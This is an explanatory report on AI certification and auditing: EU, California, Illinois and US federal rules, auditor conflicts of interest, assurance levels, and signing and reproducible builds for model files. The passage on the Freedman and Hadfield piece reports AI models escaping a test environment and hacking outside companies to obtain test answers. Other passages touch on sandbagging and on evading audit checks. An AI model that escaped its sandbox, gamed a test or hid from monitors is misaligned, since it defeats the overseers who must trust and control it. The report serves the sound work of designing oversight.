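None of this assessment is compulsory yet. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, the package is formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The postponement was meant to allow time for harmonised standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

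According to the same briefing, a system already in service when the rules begin will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore install a hiring program in November 2027 and use it for years without any conformity assessment, as long as nobody changed it much. The position of public authorities is unclear, according to the briefing. This is an odd result for a safety law because it gives operators a reason not to improve old systems.

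The notified bodies are not ready either. The inspection company DEKRA announced in March 2026 that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess the three categories of biometric AI. The British Standards Institution (BSI) began offering a similar assessment in October. Biometric Update reported that month that neither company had announced its designation as a notified body under the AI Act. DEKRA needs designation as well as accreditation to issue certificates with legal force. BSI calls its service a pilot, and customers can use it only as preparation until BSI is designated.

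Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Their providers must keep technical documentation, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. No notified body certifies these models before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. An AI Office evaluation could examine the model that customers receive, which is a more direct check than a certificate based on documents, but it happens only if the office decides to carry one out.

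### How California's product certificate became an audit of procedures

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that SB 813 began much closer to slot machine regulation. Under the original bill, the state's Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and to withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If someone sued a developer over an injury or damaged property, and the product was certified at the time, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

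The legislature removed both the certificates and the presumption. One later draft would have set up a state commission to write standards for the AI systems themselves. A California Assembly analysis describes a minimum standard based on legal requirements and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded those requirements. A subsequent draft defined a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of whether a system or model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security.

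The final law narrows covered AI audits to the "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that state law makes necessary. California's audits now focus on these controls instead of the model itself, which makes them closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a laboratory test. An auditor might test a model as part of checking those controls, but the definition doesn't require it.

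### Registered auditors and independent verification organisations

AB 1405 makes it illegal from 1 January 2029 to offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must submit its name and contact details, the laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and the procedure it follows. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

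Registering as an auditor in California is much less demanding than getting the accreditation Nevada requires of gaming laboratories. California requires auditors to assign competent people to each job, but the registration procedure doesn't check whether they have such people. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, so its main control comes after something has gone wrong.

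The law sets stricter requirements for the audit report, which must give the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, any remedies the auditor recommends, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. The auditor must also disclose anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access, and must keep the supporting records for ten years. Rules also bar auditors from auditing their own work or having a financial interest in the client.

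SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. An auditor may apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by demonstrating expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing suitable methods. The agency can suspend or end this status for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each year, IVOs must report their methods and any relevant funding changes to the state.

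SB 813 also states that no company needs an audit to develop or operate AI in California. The incentive to get one is its possible use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. Mondaq suggests that judges may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, but acknowledges that the wording is unclear. It could also help a claimant, who might produce an audit report that identified the fault that caused the harm and show that the company never repaired it.

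Neither law requires the report to identify an exact version of the model, or requires anyone to compare that version with the running service. An auditor could do both voluntarily. If the agreed scope included the live service and the company refused access to its servers, the auditor would have to disclose the refusal. The agency must also consider how well a prospective IVO can assess systems "in operation", which gives it some discretion to favour auditors who check what is running.

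### The executive order and the expert report

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 up to 1 May 2027. The auditor registry must now open in 2027 as well, though Mondaq's briefing gives the deadline as 1 May in one passage and 1 December in another. Newsom also used the order to ask a group of experts whether IVOs should work inside the leading AI companies, whether they should verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and whether the state needed a verified way to shut down dangerous models.

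The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes its proposals, which go well beyond the September laws. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

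Under the proposals, IVOs would need a licence. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continually, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu news agency report. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting them hire their own.

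Continually testing the deployed service would partly replace checking that it matches the version tested earlier. If an IVO tests the live service every week, last year's certificate matters less. But a provider could still route the IVO's questions to a better model than the one users get, so the IVO would also need access to the servers or technical evidence from them. The proposal that IVOs have sufficient access to the models could provide this, depending on how legislators define "sufficient".

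The recommendations are not law. Legislators can introduce bills starting on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Illinois makes an audit compulsory

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (S.B. 315) will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which California's current law does not. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

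The audit compares what the company did with what it promised in its own safety plan, as James and Chase Malackowski explain in an opinion piece in The Korea Times. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have access to experts in the safety of advanced models, and share no financial interest with the developer. But the law creates no licence, register or professional board, so the Malackowskis conclude that it requires a profession that does not yet exist. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written plan but lack the technical expertise. Specialist AI laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually attest to compliance, and many do research with the companies they would audit.

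The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain from a new profession. Still, their description of the gap is plausible, and it matches the difference between a management system certificate and a laboratory test report.

An audit against a company's own plan can be only as strict as the plan. If a developer promises to test each model and to serve customers exactly the tested version, the auditor has to find out whether it did. If the plan leaves out deployment, the auditor has no reason to examine the servers. A state that wanted every audit to compare the served model with the tested one would have to require every plan to include that comparison.

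People who work on these laws disagree about how much legal requirements help. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries that companies may run tests for show and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess themselves only because the law requires it. Slot machine regulation suggests that a legal minimum can work well if it is as specific as Nevada's payout rule.

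### Federal review without a published standard

The US federal government does not require AI models to be certified. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Classified tests of cybersecurity skills determine which models qualify. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

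*What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staff member in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the arrangement became a licensing system anyway. Within weeks of the order, the government had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. The commentary's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

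Without a published standard, a review of this kind cannot produce a certificate in the ordinary sense, because a laboratory needs to know what to measure and the public needs to know what a pass means. Published tests for hacking skills could help developers train models to look harmless, but a regulator could keep the individual questions secret and still publish the procedure and the criteria for a decision. A developer could also change a model after the pre-release test, and the framework as Mondaq outlines it contains no check on that.

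The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the Commerce Department body that assesses the safety of new AI models, should supply the federal expertise but is in poor shape. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, though some supporters think the connection could bring the center more money and influence.

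In Congress, a bill called the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law, and a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act includes third-party audits. The discussion draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which could suspend some of the rules in California and Illinois just as they take effect.

### What a company can buy today

Companies can now buy independent assessments from a growing commercial market. BSI, which already offered certification under ISO/IEC 42001, launched three schemes on 14 October 2026. One is a pilot for biometric systems that follows the EU's Annex VII procedure. Another assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product, using a framework from NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Customers that pass receive a certificate and may use BSI's Mark of Trust. This scheme is more specific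 than ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers a single product, but it still assesses risk management rather than the product's performance.

BSI's third scheme tests applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant or toxic. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts, retrieval system and safeguards, so a faulty chat template or a badly written system prompt can affect the result. Of the schemes now on offer, this is the closest to testing a certified build. However, the customer receives an evaluation of strengths and weaknesses, and Biometric Update's account mentions no later check on the application. Without one, a customer could change its system prompt after the test and still present a favourable report.

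The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan to help independent AI assessors grow. It counts more than 524 companies that offer AI assurance in the UK and values the sector at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It forecasts more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcomes the barriers to using AI. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the sector, which also includes companies that check their own systems. The roadmap, published by a government that has since left office, is not a certification scheme and does not require developers to have their systems tested or to prove which version they have deployed.

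*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a joint bulletin from the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, covers laboratories and certifiers that use AI in their own work, rather than the certification of AI systems. They must tell their accreditation body when they introduce AI, and they may not let it make the final decision on whether a product conforms. The bulletin still matters for AI testing because laboratories often use one language model to grade another's answers. The grading model then becomes part of the laboratory's equipment, and the laboratory has to show that it works. If the grader keeps learning, the bulletin suggests that the laboratory may need to validate it continually.

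### Malta's early experiment

Malta tried government-backed certification of AI years before these schemes. Its Digital Innovation Authority began with blockchain technology and later extended its voluntary system of technology audits to AI. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) describe this system as the first national framework of its kind that an authority with legal powers had put into practice. Several of them ran the authority at the time.

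They argue that the law should regulate activities rather than technologies. Insurance law is the right place for a rule against unlawful discrimination, because the rule should apply whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network sets the premium. A program that saves electricity by learning when its owner sleeps needs no audit. It is also impossible to draw a clear line between AI and other software. Under the Maltese system, developers could therefore volunteer for an audit, and a sector's regulator could make one compulsory.

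Both uses that Ellul and colleagues report were compulsory. Malta's financial regulator required the audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and its health authority required one for the national COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Neither was primarily an AI system. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that early demand came from regulators rather than AI developers.

Ellul and colleagues recognised that auditors could not foresee, before release, everything a learning system might do later. They favoured additional software that monitors the system in operation and intervenes if its behaviour goes outside set limits. This monitoring can catch some harmful behaviour whichever version is running, but it does not show whether that version is the one the auditor examined.

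Their approach also assumes that each system has a recognisable activity and a regulator responsible for it. They concede that they have no answer for large social media platforms, which may affect society without falling under any such regulator. They limited their argument to AI with narrow purposes and left general-purpose systems for later work. A single chatbot may discuss tax returns, rashes and job applications, so under Malta's system it would be unclear which regulator should order the audit.

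## Can a certifier paid by the developer be relied on?

BSI and its competitors are paid by the companies whose AI they assess. This gives them a reason to be lenient, because a customer that fails may hire a different certifier next time. Several proposals for regulating AI would still depend on private certifiers, and supporters of these proposals think government licences can keep the certifiers honest.

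### The case for licensed private certifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and revise them as the technology changes. Industry bodies have the skill, they argue, but nobody elected them to decide questions such as how to prevent discrimination in hiring. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies their proposal would regulate.

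Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, develop methods for achieving it and get a licence only if they show that the methods work. Every AI developer has to hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they cannot compete by being lenient, since a regulator that misses the government's outcome can lose its licence.

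In Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons, a government might require high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins. An expert panel would then license red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, and would re-examine the companies as methods of attack improve.

Compulsory testing would create paying customers, giving investors a reason to fund better tests as well as better models. The government would also oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. Competing regulators might expose one another's cheating.

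Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), a term California's new law also uses. In April, when Virginia ordered a study of the idea, Fathom (2026) described a voluntary version in which developers that pass verification receive a seal of approval and evidence they can use in court. Fathom later argued in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that participation should be compulsory where the risks are catastrophic, but conceded that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory.

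Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The public learned of these incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield therefore support the Frontier Act, the federal bill under which licensed IVOs would review the leading developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was before a House committee and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

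The incidents are a good argument for outside scrutiny, but a certificate for a released product would not have prevented them, because they happened during testing. Anthropic found its own cases only when it went back through its records, and an outside verifier would have needed those records too.

### The rating agencies before 2008

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. The top rating, AAA, was supposed to identify the safest ones. If one agency refused to give a package AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant one, and the ratings became a poor guide to risk.

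The agencies' behaviour made commercial sense. A strict agency lost customers immediately, while the penalties for leniency came perhaps a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

Suppose a certifier earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the contract if it fails the developer's faulty model. Failing the model would cost it $10 million over ten years. If it passes the model, there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers the fault and the certifier has to pay $5 million, so the expected penalty is $500,000. The certifier is therefore better off financially if it passes the model. These figures are invented, but they show why a licence that the government might one day revoke can be a weak deterrent.

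The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Customers did abandon Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the bankrupt energy company Enron, but Scholl writes that governments have avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few are left. A government with only three or four licensed AI certifiers would probably hesitate to revoke a licence for the same reason.

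Customers may not demand strict certification either. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because the buyer would bear the loss from a fire. Some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient certifier because much of the possible harm would fall on other people.

Hadfield and Clark also discuss the rating agencies, but they blame the lack of formal government oversight and the fact that the agencies were largely free from liability for their mistakes. Scholl replies that the government did certify the agencies. Both accounts can be true, since a government can certify an agency without ever checking its ratings. The disagreement is about whether governments would check the certifiers of AI, and Hadfield and Clark admit that their model cannot work if governments are unwilling to.

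There are reasons to doubt a certifier paid by the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recount that the US aviation regulator let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. Under an early draft of the federal AI legislation, the Commerce Department's AI center, which is short of money and leadership, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs).

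Bad certifiers are also harder to detect when the risk is catastrophic. A government can compare accident rates for self-driving cars every year and see which private regulator is doing badly. But the Frontier Act's standard, according to Fathom (2026), is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Catastrophes are rare, so a bad certifier could have a perfect record for years. The government would have to judge it by inspecting its work, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply.

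### An experiment with auditors in India

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

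Plants could buy an audit for as little as $200–300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently inventing their results. This happened under rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to a new system:

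- The plant had to use an auditor chosen for it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that their incentives affected their reports.

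The result supports Scholl's diagnosis, because certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion had all failed in Gujarat. It also shows that a better system is possible. But the researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

Even if only 20% of measurements are repeated, an auditor who often falsifies results is likely to have at least one of them checked. If an auditor falsifies ten measurements, and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

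Repeat checks would be harder for AI than for factories. A factory's pollution usually changes little in two weeks, but an AI service may have a new system prompt by then. A second laboratory would need the same build to repeat the test fairly, so the first laboratory should keep a copy. The two laboratories would also have to allow for random differences between runs.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

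Assigning certifiers at random addresses the main problem in the invented example above. Being strict no longer loses a certifier the contract and $10 million, so even a small expected penalty is enough to make honesty the better choice. Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the competition that was supposed to produce better tests.

He is partly right, but a regulator could make certifiers compete on accuracy rather than for the developer's approval, by paying more, or assigning more work, to those whose findings are confirmed when someone else repeats the tests. The Gujarat experiment similarly paid auditors for accuracy. However, they were measuring known pollutants with established methods, so the experiment does not show that such payments would encourage certifiers to invent new tests.

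The money to pay certifiers could instead come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or insurers. Insurers have a particular interest in accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from payment by the audited company, but do not recommend a specific alternative because the evidence is limited. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

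Auditors in other industries often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. Certifiers that specialize in the most advanced AI would find it difficult to stay below that level, because a certifier with five equally large clients would get 20% of its income from each.

A cooling-off period, during which people who leave a developer may not audit it, has a similar drawback, because many of the few qualified experts have recently worked for developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that these experts could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has no financial stake in the developer.

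They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. It would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine or expel bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The US model did not remove the basic conflict of interest, because companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that the law that created the board did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the financial regulator had supported such a rule. Public inspectors also need checking. Ronald Harris rigged slot machines while working for Nevada's gambling regulator.

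### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest certifier can report only on what it could examine. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to audits of a developer's safety and security, and the higher ones cover the whole company. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI or promote outside verification, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing.

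| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Check on the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of one system through an API (an interface for sending requests), plus a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Most of the company's statements | Little beyond the company's word |
| 2: moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews, over months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Statistical comparison of the audited and deployed models, with some monitoring |
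| 3: high | All models and their training data, with authority to examine any decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Continuous automated monitoring, with the certificate downgraded after important changes |
| 4: very high | Everything at level 3, plus hardware and buildings, with several audit teams and surprise inspections | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Signed reports from the hardware, tamper-evident logs and destructive tests of sample hardware |

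Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI, meaning systems less than about a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, which is more than FTX's accountants were fined.

Level 2 is the lowest level at which the auditor checks that the audited model is the deployed one. The statistical comparison may reveal that the company has swapped the weights, but there has been little research on whether it can detect a new system prompt, filter or method of speeding up the computation.

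### Why the higher levels were out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 to be very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought large investments might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but stressed that both dates were uncertain.

One obstacle is proving that the company has disclosed everything. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry out a model's weights on a USB stick. Auditors could compare the company's total computing capacity with the work it has declared. If a company has 100,000 processors and its records account for 95,000, the other 5,000 might be running an undisclosed model. This comparison is technically hard, and it would miss a small change to a declared service. Brundage and colleagues therefore also suggest rewarding employees who report omissions.

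Auditors also need to see the information that companies most want to keep secret. Secure hardware can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and without the company seeing the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still require too much computation to be practical at scale.

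Finally, the checks must continue after the auditor's visit. Large banks and nuclear power plants in the United States have on-site inspectors, and AI developers could have them too. A data centre could also send the auditor a small stream of agreed measurements through a data diode, a device that carries information in only one direction, so the auditor could not use the connection to send commands into the data centre.

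Level 4 must work even against a company that attacks the monitoring equipment. Countries would need this standard for a treaty on AI, but it is probably excessive for the parcel chatbot.

### What an API, the weights and the logs can show

Suppose a certifier wants to know how often the parcel chatbot helps with dangerous requests. It has access only through an API, which it uses to send the chatbot 3,000 requests drawn at random from a large collection. The chatbot refuses them all. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of 3,000 refusals would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is below 5% for any $p$ above 0.1%. The certifier can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 requests from that collection.

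The finding does not cover an attacker who spends a week searching for an unusual wording that works, or a service that treats the certifier differently from other customers. Failures are more conclusive, because if the chatbot writes working attack code even once, the certifier knows that it can.

A certifier that has the weights can run the model on its own computers and identify it by its hash. It can train the model further to see whether an attacker could remove its safeguards, and examine the model's internal calculations for signs of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). These tests support much stronger conclusions about the model's capabilities, but they reveal little about the shop's service, because the same weights can behave very differently on another serving stack, as Kimi K2's did. The certifier also cannot tell from the weights which model the shop's servers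 have loaded.

If the certifier also has the serving code and logs, it can rebuild the service and check how the shop used it. Suppose the logs list 100,000 conversations from June and the configuration that handled each one, and the certifier examines 500 at random. If 5% of the conversations went through an unapproved configuration, the sample should contain about 25 of them, and the chance of finding none is negligible. Logs like these could have revealed the misrouted requests at Anthropic.

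However, the shop writes its own logs and could leave out the unapproved conversations. The certifier can test for this by posing as an ordinary customer throughout June and then checking that the logs include its own conversations. Like the unannounced visits in Gujarat, this works only if the shop cannot tell which customers are inspectors.

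## How can released model files be tied to the version that was tested?

If the hashes of a model's files match those in a laboratory's report, they are the files the laboratory tested, but the match does not show where the files came from. Somebody may have altered the inference engine while compiling it, or the weights while converting them to a smaller format. Outsiders can detect such changes in ordinary software by repeating the build, but with an AI service they can do this for only some of the files, and in practice not for the trained weights.

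### Rebuilding a program to check it

GLI compiles a slot machine's source code itself to check whether the result matches the manufacturer's program. Supporters of reproducible builds want anyone to be able to run the same check on free software.

Most people install programs that somebody else compiled, and an attacker who controls the compiling computer can add code that appears nowhere in the source. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) gives the example of SolarWinds, a US software company that signed and shipped its product after attackers had inserted malicious code during the build. Customers who checked the signature found it valid. An independent rebuild from the clean source would have produced different bytes from those SolarWinds shipped.

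Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages, has worked on this problem for more than a decade. When Debian's computers build a package, they record the versions of the compiler and libraries in a file. An independent rebuilder uses that file to recreate the environment, recompiles the source code and compares the bytes. In May 2026, the bytes matched for 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release, and for 98.3% of the packages that are the same on every processor (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, also runs a stricter test that varies the build conditions, and 95.4% of packages pass it.

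Contributors had to fix 4,347 bugs to get this far. Levsen writes that the usual causes are timestamps, followed by build paths, the names of the folders in which programs were compiled. Developers can fix the timestamps by using the date of the last change to the source code. In July 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) was still listing packages that recorded the build date, included log files by accident, or produced different output when built in another time zone.

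Since 9 May 2026, Debian has kept new packages out of its next release if it can't reproduce them, as Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible may stay for now.

The software that serves AI models is much further behind. Inference engines such as vLLM depend heavily on Python packages, and Cannon writes that Python still has no defined way to make reproducible builds. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues of 12,180 popular Python releases. One automated rebuilding tool produced identical bytes in 15.4% of its rebuilds and another in 19.1%. A program that ignores harmless differences accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source code. But a verifier who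 uses such a program has to trust somebody's rules about which differences are harmless, which isn't necessary when comparing two hashes.

The amount of software to rebuild is also large. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects of the kind companies use to build and run AI. Together they depend on 11,508 packages and contain about 392 million lines of code. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. The malicious version stole users' cloud passwords and keys.

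A laboratory that can't reproduce an engine could certify a copy it compiled itself, as US laboratories do with voting machines. It should also archive every package the engine needs. Another study in the Reproducible Builds report tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Only 83% still compiled, and most of the rest failed because packages they needed had disappeared.

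### What a signature adds

Rebuilding a program shows which source code it came from, and a digital signature shows who approved the files. AI developers have begun to sign their models using a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

A released model consists of many files, including the weights, tokenizer and settings. OpenSSF describes a format that lists all the files with their hashes and puts one signature on the whole list. The check then fails if somebody combines this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, whereas if developers had signed each file separately, every signature would still be valid.

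NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how this works in NGC, the company's model catalogue. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. A user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a free program that recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. NVIDIA recommends checking the program's hash too, since a tampered copy could report any signature as valid. Google's model site Kaggle has also adopted the specification, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

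Traditional signing requires developers to keep a private key secret for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this with what Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls "keyless signing". The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account. It also records the event in a public transparency log. The user still has to check who signed, because a stranger can produce a valid signature under their own name. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore require the user to enter the expected identity. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to look for a particular address at ibm.com.

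A developer's valid signature on a model doesn't mean that a laboratory has tested it, and the signature stays valid when the model is out of date. If a developer signs a model in January, then fixes a dangerous fault and signs a new version in June, a provider that still serves the January version can show customers a genuine signature. To rely on a certificate, customers need to compare the files with the manifest that the laboratory signed, not just check the developer's signature.

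### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record is a signed statement about how a file was produced. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what such a record should contain for a trained model: the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of processor, and the hashes of the resulting files. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching a good record to a different model.

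Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that checks these records before a company uses a model. If a model arrives unsigned and in a file format that can run hidden code when opened, the gate would quarantine it until somebody investigates. They have not yet tested the gate, and they acknowledge that intact files with a good record can still contain a backdoor.

A provenance record is also reliable only if whoever wrote it was honest. A reproducible build will expose a developer's lie about which source code went into a program. But to find out whether a developer left a dataset out of a model's record, outsiders would have to train the model again, and even then they probably couldn't be sure.

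### Why outsiders can't rebuild the weights

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, writes that a model's weights depend on the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the version of every piece of software, the processors, and how the processors are connected, as well as on the training code and data.

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, many processors work on different pieces of data, and the system adds up their results. The order of the additions can vary from run to run, which can change the rounding. Because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, a difference in the last decimal place early on can affect everything afterwards. Two honest runs with the same code and data can therefore give different weights, and so different hashes.

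Engineers can prevent this in some cases. Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues, who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the random numbers and replacing operations that gave varying results. But exact repetition generally requires the same kind of processor and the same software versions. It also requires the original data, which developers often can't legally share because it contains personal information or copyrighted text. A second training run also costs money. Hatta supports reproducible training but concedes that, at 2026 prices, it would be unrealistic to require it for a model with a trillion weights.

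Even an exact match from repeating a model's training would be less useful than a matching build is for a slot machine. GLI's reviewers read the source code, so once they know that it produced the program, they know a lot about what the program does. Nobody can work out how a model will answer a question by reading its training code and data. Cesarano and Monperrus draw this distinction between files with explicit written logic, such as scripts and prompts, and files whose behaviour comes from training. Repeating the training could show that a developer had told the truth about its data, but the laboratory would still have to test the model.

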